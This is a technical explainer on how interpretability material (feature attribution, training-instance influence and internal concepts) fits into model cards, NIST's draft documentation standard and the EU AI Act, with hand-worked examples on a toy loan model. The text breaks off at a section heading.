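# Interpretability in model documentation: feature attribution, training-instance influence and internal concepts

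## Where model documentation makes room for explanations

A model card is a structured public document that describes what developers built a machine-learning model for, how they tested it and where it is likely to fail. Some model cards also include material meant to explain the model's predictions, such as a table of scores for the inputs that mattered, a list of training examples that shaped an output, or a dictionary of concepts that researchers found inside the network. The field that produces this material is called interpretability, and an interpretability artefact is anything produced by an explanation method and published by a developer.

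In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), a group mostly at Google, proposed the model card, a record of one to two pages with nine sections. The sections run from model details and intended use, through the data and test results, to ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues were worried that face recognition and other commercial systems had gone into use with errors that fell hardest on particular groups, and that these errors came to light only after the people affected reported them. The card therefore focuses on performance broken down by group. Interpretability has no section of its own, but the paper lists it among the details a developer might add and gives three example methods, including saliency maps (pictures that highlight the pixels a prediction depended on).

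A system card is a longer document, mostly on safety testing, that AI laboratories publish with a major model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. The card it analyses, from the US laboratory Anthropic, is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. System cards also cover more than a trained network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model in two configurations with different safeguards.

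### A loan model small enough to work by hand

Explanation methods rest on five terms: parameter, activation, training example, loss and gradient. A toy model is enough to show all of them.

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a tiny network. It takes two inputs: *d*, the applicant's debts as a share of yearly income, and *m*, the number of payments the applicant has missed. It computes one number in the middle and then a score:

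*h* = max(0, *d* + 0.5*m* − 0.6)

score = 0.8 − 0.7*h*

The bank lends if the score is at least 0.5. An applicant with *d* = 0.6 and *m* = 2 gets *h* = 1 and a score of 0.1, so the bank declines.

The numbers 0.5, −0.6, 0.8, −0.7 and the unwritten 1 in front of *d* are the model's parameters. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every applicant. *h* is an activation, a number that the network computes at an intermediate layer while it processes an input, so it changes with every applicant. This toy model has five parameters and one activation. A large language model has billions of parameters, and thousands of activations per layer for every word it processes.

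A training example is one record from which the model learns. Here it is a past loan and its outcome, 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The loss measures how wrong the model is on a record, and a common choice is the squared difference between score and outcome. If a past borrower had the same figures as our applicant and repaid, the loss on that record is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

A gradient is the set of rates at which one quantity changes as each of several others changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. For the parameter −0.7, the rate is 2 × (0.1 − 1) × 1 = −1.8. Because the rate is negative, raising this parameter lowers the loss, so training raises the parameter by a small fraction of 1.8. If the fraction is a tenth, −0.7 becomes −0.52. That change alone would raise our applicant's score from 0.1 to 0.28. Training adjusts the other parameters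 in the same way, then moves on to the next record.

### Three questions about one output

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one notation for the main kinds of explanation. A model *f* gives an output *f*(*x*) for an input *x* with features *x*₁ to *x*_d. To explain that single output, a method assigns scores to the input features, written φᵢ(*x*), to the training examples, written ψⱼ(*x*), or to components of the network such as single neurons, written γₖ(*x*).

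Two ways of measuring how much each input feature mattered to the refusal give opposite rankings. The first is the gradient of the score with respect to the inputs. The score falls by 0.7 per unit of *d* and by 0.35 per missed payment, so debt ranks first. The second is to remove each input in turn. The score rises to 0.52 with *d* at zero and to 0.8 with *m* at zero, so missed payments rank first. (Either change would have turned the refusal into an approval.) Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change per unit and removal measures the effect of a large one. If a model card gives only a ranking, readers can't tell which of the two its developer computed.

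Training-instance influence describes how the applicant's score would differ if the bank had never trained on a certain past loan. In the toy example, a single training step on one repaid loan moved the score by 0.18. The applicant can't use this fact, but it could help the bank find an error in its data, for instance if the borrower had defaulted and a clerk recorded the loan as repaid. Zhang and colleagues count the search for mislabelled data among the main uses of influence scores.

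The question about the network's internals is what *h* represents. It rises with debt and missed payments, so one might label it "financial strain". But if younger applicants in this bank's records miss more payments, *h* also tracks age, which would matter much more to someone auditing the model for discrimination. A name for an activation is a claim about how it behaves across many applicants, and a score for one applicant cannot establish that claim. The component scores in Zhang and colleagues' notation measure how much a part of the network contributed to one output, not what that part represents.

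The three kinds of explanation would show different things about a chatbot that is asked whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets and replies that the user should check with a pharmacist first. Feature attribution might show that the answer depended almost entirely on the words "ibuprofen" and "blood-pressure". Training-instance influence might trace it to patient leaflets, forum threads, or the sample replies the developer later used to teach the model to be careful. A study of internal concepts might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever two drugs interact, or only one that appears whenever a question touches on health. Two chatbots could give the same reply and have the same word scores even if one has picked up some pharmacology and the other hedges on everything medical.

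Unlike the loan model, which outputs one number, the chatbot writes its reply word by word, choosing each word from a list of candidates with probabilities. Whoever explains the reply also has to decide which probability to explain, such as the probability of the word "pharmacist" or of the whole sentence.

The techniques for answering these different questions are largely the same, which is the main argument of Zhang and colleagues. Researchers can hide part of an image and watch the prediction change, leave out a training example and retrain, or disturb a neuron and run the model again. All three are perturbations, but they require different amounts of computation, since hiding an input takes one more run of the model and removing a training example takes a new round of training. The shared techniques have led to shared names. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a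 joint result among the players who produced it, underlies SHAP for input features, Data Shapley for training examples and Neuron Shapley for neurons. A model card entry headed "Shapley values" could therefore be about any of the three.

### The places provided

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, provides developers with an *Annotated Model Card Template*. Explanations go under "Model Examination", between the evaluation results and the environmental impact. The section is marked "optional", and the note beneath the heading begins, "This is an experimental section some developers are beginning to add". The note adds only that work on explainability or interpretability may go there. Hugging Face gives more guidance for other parts of the template, such as evaluation, where it asks for a description of the test data, the factors that might change the model's behaviour,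 and the metrics. It also divides most of the card among three roles (the developer, a specialist in technology and society, and a project organiser), but assigns Model Examination to none of them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft standard for documenting AI datasets and models, AI 300-1, in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out eight top-level fields for a model and a default profile that divides them into finer ones. Field 4.3 of the profile, "Explainability and Interpretability", is optional and covers any efforts to ensure that people can understand and interpret how the model produces its outputs, and can reason about them "counterfactually", that is, work out what the output would have been if something had been different. For example, someone might work out what the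 output would have been if the loan applicant had missed no payments. This mention of counterfactual reasoning is the closest that any of these templates or laws comes to specifying a form of explanation.

The field's wording fits some explanations better than others. A developer who builds a model from short, readable rules has clearly made the kind of effort it describes. A developer who trains an opaque network and then computes attribution scores has explained the model without making the model itself more understandable, and might reasonably wonder whether the scores belong in the field. The column for further guidance is blank, whereas Amironesei and Dunietz provide for methods, datasets, metrics and confidence intervals in the evaluation fields of the same profile.

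The standard would be voluntary, and a developer who left 4.3 empty could still claim to conform to it. The draft covers datasets and models but not entire AI systems, and it defines a model as an architecture plus its parameters. Many chatbots run behind separate filters that check what the model writes, and the reason such a filter blocked an answer would be outside the document's scope. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026. It plans to publish a final version and submit it to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work.

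NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) listed this material under governance as "Explainability", next to compliance and documentation practices. The longer version in its appendix called it "Interpretability" and placed it directly after codes of conduct. The 2026 draft moves it to design, after the model's architecture and the performance metrics that its developers aimed for. This is an improvement, because a design entry is a statement about the model that an outsider with access to the model could check, whereas a governance entry describes how an organisation conducts itself. However, the material is still not under evaluation, where the draft collects evidence.

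The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the three with legal force, and its duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The definitions beside the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page describe a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses the system for more than personal purposes. If a software firm sells the loan model to the bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer, so Article 13 requires the firm to give instructions to the bank, but not to the applicant.

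Those instructions must cover, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output" and whatever information deployers need to interpret that output. They must also describe any technical measures that help deployers with interpretation, without that qualifier. Annex IV lists the contents of the technical file that a provider keeps for the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the file includes the system's general logic, what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". The annex does not define "parameters". In machine learning, the word refers to the numerical values a model learns, but a large model has billions of these, so the drafters more likely had input features or design settings in mind. The annex also calls for the provenance and main characteristics of the training data, which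 describe a dataset as a whole and do not show which records shaped a given decision.

The loan model falls under these rules because AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) from Leaseurope, a leasing trade association. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page instead puts ordinary chatbots in a lighter tier, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

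The high-risk rules also do not bind anyone yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. The Annex III date was 2 August 2026 until an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

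Hugging Face's section, NIST's field and the Act's two provisions do not name a method or set a test that an explanation must pass before a developer may present it as an account of what the model does. The bank's software supplier could print either the gradient ranking or the removal ranking and satisfy all of these, even though the two rankings contradict each other. Technical standards may one day narrow the choice in Europe, because Annex IV requires providers to list the harmonised standards they applied or describe the solutions they adopted instead.

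NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for its voluntary AI risk framework, recommends using several methods, such as feature importance, to explain systems. It warns that "explanations may not accurately summarize complex systems" and recommends testing them for fidelity, consistency and robustness. Fidelity here is close to what most researchers call faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does, rather than how convincing it looks. The playbook suggests recording the results in model cards, but it gives no procedure for measuring fidelity and no minimum acceptable score.

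## Feature attribution: how scores are computed and what has been proved

Feature attribution divides one prediction into a score for each input feature, such as a column, word or pixel. Any such division needs a baseline, which is the input or set of inputs used for comparison. For example, someone who wants to know how much two missed payments hurt a loan applicant has to choose whether to compare them with no missed payments, the average number, or the number typical of people with similar debts.

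The common methods can be worked out by hand on the toy loan model, where *h* = max(0, *d* + 0.5*m* − 0.6) and the score is 0.8 − 0.7*h*. The applicant had debts *d* of 0.6 and *m* = 2 missed payments, and scored 0.1. If the baseline is someone with no debts and no missed payments, who scores 0.8, there is a drop of 0.7 to divide between the two features.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient takes the least computation of any attribution method, needing only a single pass through a neural network from output back to input. Many practitioners turn the applicant's rates (−0.7 per unit of debt and −0.35 per missed payment) into amounts by multiplying each one by the feature's value, which gives −0.42 for debt and −0.70 for missed payments. These add up to −1.12, but the actual drop is only 0.7. The sum is too large because the slope at the applicant's position does not hold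 all the way back to the baseline. The model is flat wherever *d* + 0.5*m* is below 0.6.

Gradient scores can also miss a feature entirely where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). Its output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit for moving the output from 0 to 1.

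Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

The method averages a feature's gradient over the line and multiplies the average by how much the feature changes along it. For the loan applicant, *h* stays at zero until α reaches 0.375, so both gradients are zero up to that point. After it, they are −0.7 for debt and −0.35 for missed payments. The averages are therefore 62.5% of those figures, and the scores are 0.6 × −0.7 × 0.625 = −0.2625 for debt and 2 × −0.35 × 0.625 = −0.4375 for missed payments, which add up to exactly −0.7. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

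Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. With a black baseline, any black pixel in the picture has the same value as the baseline, so it scores zero however much the model depends on it.

### Shapley values

In the Shapley value, which dates from 1953, features take the part of players who join a game one at a time in random order, and a feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins. For *n* features the formula is

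φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature *i*. The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S have joined before *i*. The value function *v*(S) is the rule that says what the model's output is taken to be when only the features in S are present.

If absent features in the loan model take their baseline values, the output is 0.8 with neither feature, 0.8 with debt alone, 0.52 with missed payments alone and 0.1 with both. Debt doesn't change the output if it is added first and lowers it by 0.42 if added second, for an average of −0.21. Missed payments lower the output by 0.28 if added first and by 0.70 if added second, for an average of −0.49. The two averages sum to −0.7, the same total as with Integrated Gradients, but the total is split differently between the features.

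Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known version of this approach. They proved that, among explanations that consist of a constant plus one score for each feature present, only those using Shapley values meet three conditions. The constant and the scores must add up to the prediction. Absent features must score zero. A feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

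The uniqueness proof takes the value function as given, but many are possible. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argued that this choice makes the uniqueness result meaningless, since each value function has its own "unique" Shapley values. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes three common value functions by how they fill in absent features. The first fixes them at one baseline, the second draws them from the data without regard to the features present, and the third draws them from the data given the features present.

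Computing Shapley values exactly means evaluating every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. KernelSHAP instead draws random subsets, runs the model on each and fits a weighted linear regression. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that a fit over all subsets would return the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP works with any model that someone can run.

TreeSHAP is faster but works only with decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that it computes exact values in time proportional to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* their depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 1.2 million basic steps. But TreeSHAP supports two value functions, which give different scores whenever features are correlated.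 If a model card mentions only "TreeSHAP", readers can't tell which one the developer used.

### LIME and other local surrogates

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the standard version, LIME. It describes the input as a list of parts that are either on or off, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then switches off random parts and runs the original model on each altered copy. Finally it fits a linear model *g* to the results by minimising

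Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *z* is an altered copy, π(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for the complexity of *g*. For text, the penalty limits *g* to a fixed number of words. The coefficients of *g* are the attribution scores.

The loan model has only four possible copies. Suppose the original gets weight 1, the two copies with one feature switched off get 1/2 each, and the copy with both off gets 1/4. The best linear fit then scores debt at −0.28 and missed payments at −0.56. These scores add up to −0.84, and the surrogate predicts about 0.15 for the applicant, while the model's actual score is 0.1. Different weights would give a different error. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb, and replacing them with the weights that produce Shapley values gives KernelSHAP.

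| Method | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × feature value | −0.42 | −0.70 | −1.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.26 | −0.44 | −0.70 |
| Shapley values | −0.21 | −0.49 | −0.70 |
| LIME, with the weights above | −0.28 | −0.56 | −0.84 |

LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. One explanation showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

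The LIME paper also describes cases that the method cannot handle. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch of the image is responsible, so switching patches off will not reveal the reason. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will fit well. Developers can measure the surrogate's fit on the altered copies of the input and publish it next to the scores. LIME also samples these copies at random, so two runs can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty.

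### Matching the method to the model

TreeSHAP is the natural choice for tabular data and an ensemble of trees. Integrated Gradients does not apply there because trees have no useful gradients. Gradients and Integrated Gradients suit neural networks with numerical or image inputs, provided the developer can access the network's internals. KernelSHAP and LIME need only the model's outputs, so an outsider can use them on a model behind a web service, but they must run the model many times. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest on a laptop, but about ten minutes for one prediction of an image network.

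Long generated text is hard for all of these attribution methods. Fully explaining a chatbot's reply requires a separate set of scores for each word in the reply. A 2,000-word prompt and a 500-word reply would require a million scores, and Integrated Gradients with 50 points on the line between the baseline and the input would need 25,000 gradient computations. A developer could instead explain the probability of the whole reply, but the scores would then not show which part of the prompt led to which sentence.

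Each word of the reply becomes input for the words after it. If the developer holds the earlier words fixed while explaining the last sentence, the prompt gets no credit for its effect on those words. If the model regenerates them instead, the new reply may not contain a matching last sentence to explain.

It is also unclear how to represent an absent word. Deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning instead of removing information, and a vector of zeros doesn't correspond to any word. Attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each earlier word, may not be a reliable substitute for attribution. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions.

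### Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance

Attribution methods are hard to check by experiment alone, because a strange result may come from the model or the method. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore started from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have.

Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. When the baseline is a set of inputs, the baseline output is the average over that set. Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values and DeepLIFT are complete. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the network layer by layer. Plain gradients and LIME are not complete in general, as the totals for the loan model show.

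Sensitivity has two parts. The first requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Every complete method meets this requirement, but gradients fail it in flat regions. The second, also called the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for any feature that the model's output does not depend on. Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet it, while Shapley values meet it only under some value functions.

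Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if their internals differ. This matters because training can produce the same function with different parameters. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as invariant, along with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradients and Integrated Gradients are also invariant, because the chain rule gives the same gradient however many intermediate steps a network takes.

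DeepLIFT and a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not generally hold. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two equivalent networks that receive different attributions under these methods. Sarpong and Commey mark both methods as invariant under certain propagation rules in one table and as only conditionally invariant in another, but the counterexample should count for more than these entries.

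These properties rule out some methods but leave more than one. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) restates the theorem behind Integrated Gradients. The theorem covers any method that is complete and invariant, gives unused features a score of zero, and gives a weighted sum of two models the same weighted sum of their scores. Such a method must add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, or average the results over several such paths. Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley values with a fixed baseline also treat them alike, but average over all the paths that switch features one at a time.

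Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even about a simple function. For the minimum of *x*₁ and *x*₂, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, called a preference for either method "somewhat subjective".

### Two features that are always equal

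Janzing and colleagues use a simple example to show how much attribution scores depend on the value function. A model takes two features and returns the first: *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. The input to explain is (1, 1). The model's output for it is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

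| Features present | Output if the absent feature is drawn independently | Output if the absent feature is drawn given the one present |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley scores** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

The columns differ only where *x*₂ alone is present. With independent drawing, *x*₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of *x*₂, so the average output stays at 0.5. Conditioning on *x*₂ = 1 makes *x*₁ certain to be 1, so the output is 1. With conditioning, the feature added first therefore gets the whole 0.5 and the other gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.25.

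Both pairs of scores are correct, but for different purposes. Marginal (or interventional) scores show which inputs the program uses. Here they are (0.5, 0), since changing *x*₂ never changes the output. Conditional (or observational) scores show which features help to predict the output. Here they are (0.25, 0.25), since knowing either feature is enough.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but assumed that features are independent to make it computable. Janzing and colleagues argued that this simplification was right and the original definition wrong, and warned against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the conditional version as standard and aims to estimate it better.

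Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, take the more sensible view that the choice depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset the features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because the model's log odds were a weighted sum of the features, so each feature's interventional score equals the drop in log odds when that feature is reset.

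Their other, more informative test used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a linear model that drops most features and tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to relevant genes that the model had dropped.

An auditor looking for discrimination could want either version of the scores. Chen and colleagues found that conditional scores gave body mass index some importance in a model of five-year mortality that did not use it, because the index was correlated with other features. They suggest using this effect to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a protected trait. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the same effect could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses the trait itself.

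*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also describes a technical weakness in each version. Interventional scores come partly from running the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) in the example, where training did not constrain its behaviour. Conditional scores require an estimate of how all the features depend on one another. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that if this estimate uses only exact matches in the training data, and each of an applicant's values is unique, every feature gets the same score.

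Correlated features can make scores unstable even after a developer has picked a version. A model that returned *x*₂ would fit the same data perfectly, but its interventional scores would be (0, 0.5). Retraining could therefore reverse the ranking without changing any prediction on real data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in general, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if equally good models rank correlated features differently. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not scores that add up. In the example, the conditional scores are (0.25, 0.25) for both models, so they are stable but cannot show which feature each model uses.

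### The impossibility theorem

Many people use attribution scores as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is safe. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

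The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question. A single training example outside the neighbourhood is enough to meet the baseline condition. Second, for any behaviour near the input that the user wants to test for, the class of possible models contains every function that behaves that way inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

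Now take two candidate behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", and any rule for choosing between them from the scores alone. Let the rule's specificity be its lowest chance of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the lowest chance across all models with the second. (This is the statistician's sensitivity, not the axiom.) The theorem states that

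specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that ignores the scores already achieves equality. No rule based on a complete and linear method can guarantee anything better.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the input is 5, the baseline is 0, and the model outputs 0.6 at 5 and 0.2 at 0. Completeness requires the score to be 0.4, the difference between the two outputs. The score is the same whether the output is rising or falling at 5. The proof extends this idea by showing that, for any score and any behaviour near the input, the class contains a model with both, because the model's behaviour farther from the input can be chosen to produce that score.

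The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP misleads on any particular model. Integrated Gradients satisfies all the axioms above, and the theorem applies to it because it satisfies two of them. The theorem therefore does not show that no method can satisfy a reasonable list of axioms, which is roughly how Sarpong and Commey summarise it.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. For models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a bell curve, they prove that, given a suitable baseline, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at the input between a quarter and half of the time. In networks they trained on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on most tasks.

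The theorem leaves several ways to learn how a model behaves near an input. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. If the model is known to be linear, most methods describe it correctly. And anyone who can run the model can simply try other inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the output changes by at most *L* per unit of the feature, then *n* random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability at least

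1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that isn't there. With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials already give about 92%. The cost grows exponentially when several features vary together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 trials. For a bank that wants to tell an applicant whether one fewer missed payment would help, one extra run of the model is both cheaper and more reliable than an attribution.

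### What a stated choice can fix

Sarpong and Commey respond to the field's disagreements by arguing that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", so scores are meaningful only relative to the choices behind them. They illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0). Both results are valid. In the second case, the first feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, so it gets no credit. Sarpong and Commey turn the argument into a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions.

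The reply works well against the complaint that methods contradict one another, but less well against Bilodeau and colleagues, because a score can be precise once the choices are stated and still be the wrong thing to consult. The bank's software supplier could write that, compared with an applicant who has no debts and no missed payments, and with absent features set to that applicant's values, debt accounts for 0.21 of the drop in score. That sentence is true, and an outsider with access to the model could check it, but it does not tell the applicant whether paying off a little debt would help.

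### Why a score is not a causal effect in the world

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of a real person or object from the number entered into the model to represent it. Interventional Shapley values summarise the causal effects of changing such numbers on the model's output. Computing them requires no knowledge of how features affect one another in the real world, so the values don't describe those relationships, though the word "interventional" may suggest that they do.

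Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu from symptoms such as sneezing and headache. If sneezing has a high score, deleting it from the record may well lower the predicted probability of flu, but stopping the patient from sneezing would not cure the flu that causes it.

Real features also change together. In the loan model, cutting the applicant's debts from 0.6 to 0.4 of income raises the score from 0.1 to 0.24 if missed payments stay at two. But if the applicant pays down the debt with money set aside for the next instalment, and so misses a third payment, the score falls to −0.11. No attribution computed from the model alone could have predicted this, because the applicant's finances, not the model, link the two features.

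*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a way to include such links. The user supplies the known causal relationships between features, and the method separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. The result is only as good as this causal knowledge, which developers often lack and cannot learn from the training data alone. The method also still measures effects on the prediction, so the bank would have to study borrowers to find out whether a change in the applicant's debts would make the loan more likely to be repaid.

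## Training-instance influence: how it is computed and what has been proved

Feature attribution takes a trained model as given. Training-instance influence concerns the data used to train the model, and covers the effect of removing a training example or changing its weight.

### The leave-one-out effect

The leave-one-out effect compares a model trained on all *n* examples with a model trained on all but one of them. If θ̂ stands for the parameters after training on everything and θ̂₋ᵢ for the parameters after training without example *i*, the effect on the prediction for an input *x* is

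*f*(*x*; θ̂₋ᵢ) − *f*(*x*; θ̂)

Directly measuring a training example's effect on the model takes one extra training run. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so scoring them all would take 104 days even at three minutes a run. Large language models have far more training examples, and each run takes far longer.

An influence function is a formula that estimates training-instance influence without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for linear models and small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

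### Deriving the influence function

Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on example *z* and *R*(θ) the average loss over all *n* examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize *R*.

The derivation starts by giving one example *z* a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so setting ε to −1/*n* removes *z*.

The next step is to find how far the parameters move. At the new minimum θ_ε the gradient must be zero:

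∇*R*(θ_ε) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ_ε) = 0

Call the move Δ = θ_ε − θ̂. The gradient of *R* was zero at θ̂, so after a small move it is about *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, which records how fast the gradient changes in each direction. The gradient of *L* barely changes over a small move, so its value at θ̂ will do. That leaves *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

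Δ ≈ −ε *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

The last step converts the move into a change in the prediction by multiplying it by the prediction's own gradient. With ε = −1/*n*, the estimated effect of removing *z* is

(1/*n*) × ∇*f*(*x*, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

The rightmost term, ∇*L*, is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and it is largest for examples that the model fits badly. *H*⁻¹ makes the resulting parameter change larger in directions where the loss on the rest of the data rises slowly. ∇*f* determines how much that change affects this particular prediction.

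The formula gives the exact rate of change at ε = 0 if the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and training has reached that point. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters meets these conditions. Koh and Liang trained such a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children. The cause was not apparent from the coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But for a randomly chosen misclassified child, the four children in the training data had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as any other patient's.

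The sign of an influence score has different meanings in different papers. Koh and Liang measure how giving a training example more weight changes the loss on a test case, so a positive score means that the example makes the prediction worse. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. A published list of scores therefore needs to define what a positive score means.

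### Four numbers worked by hand

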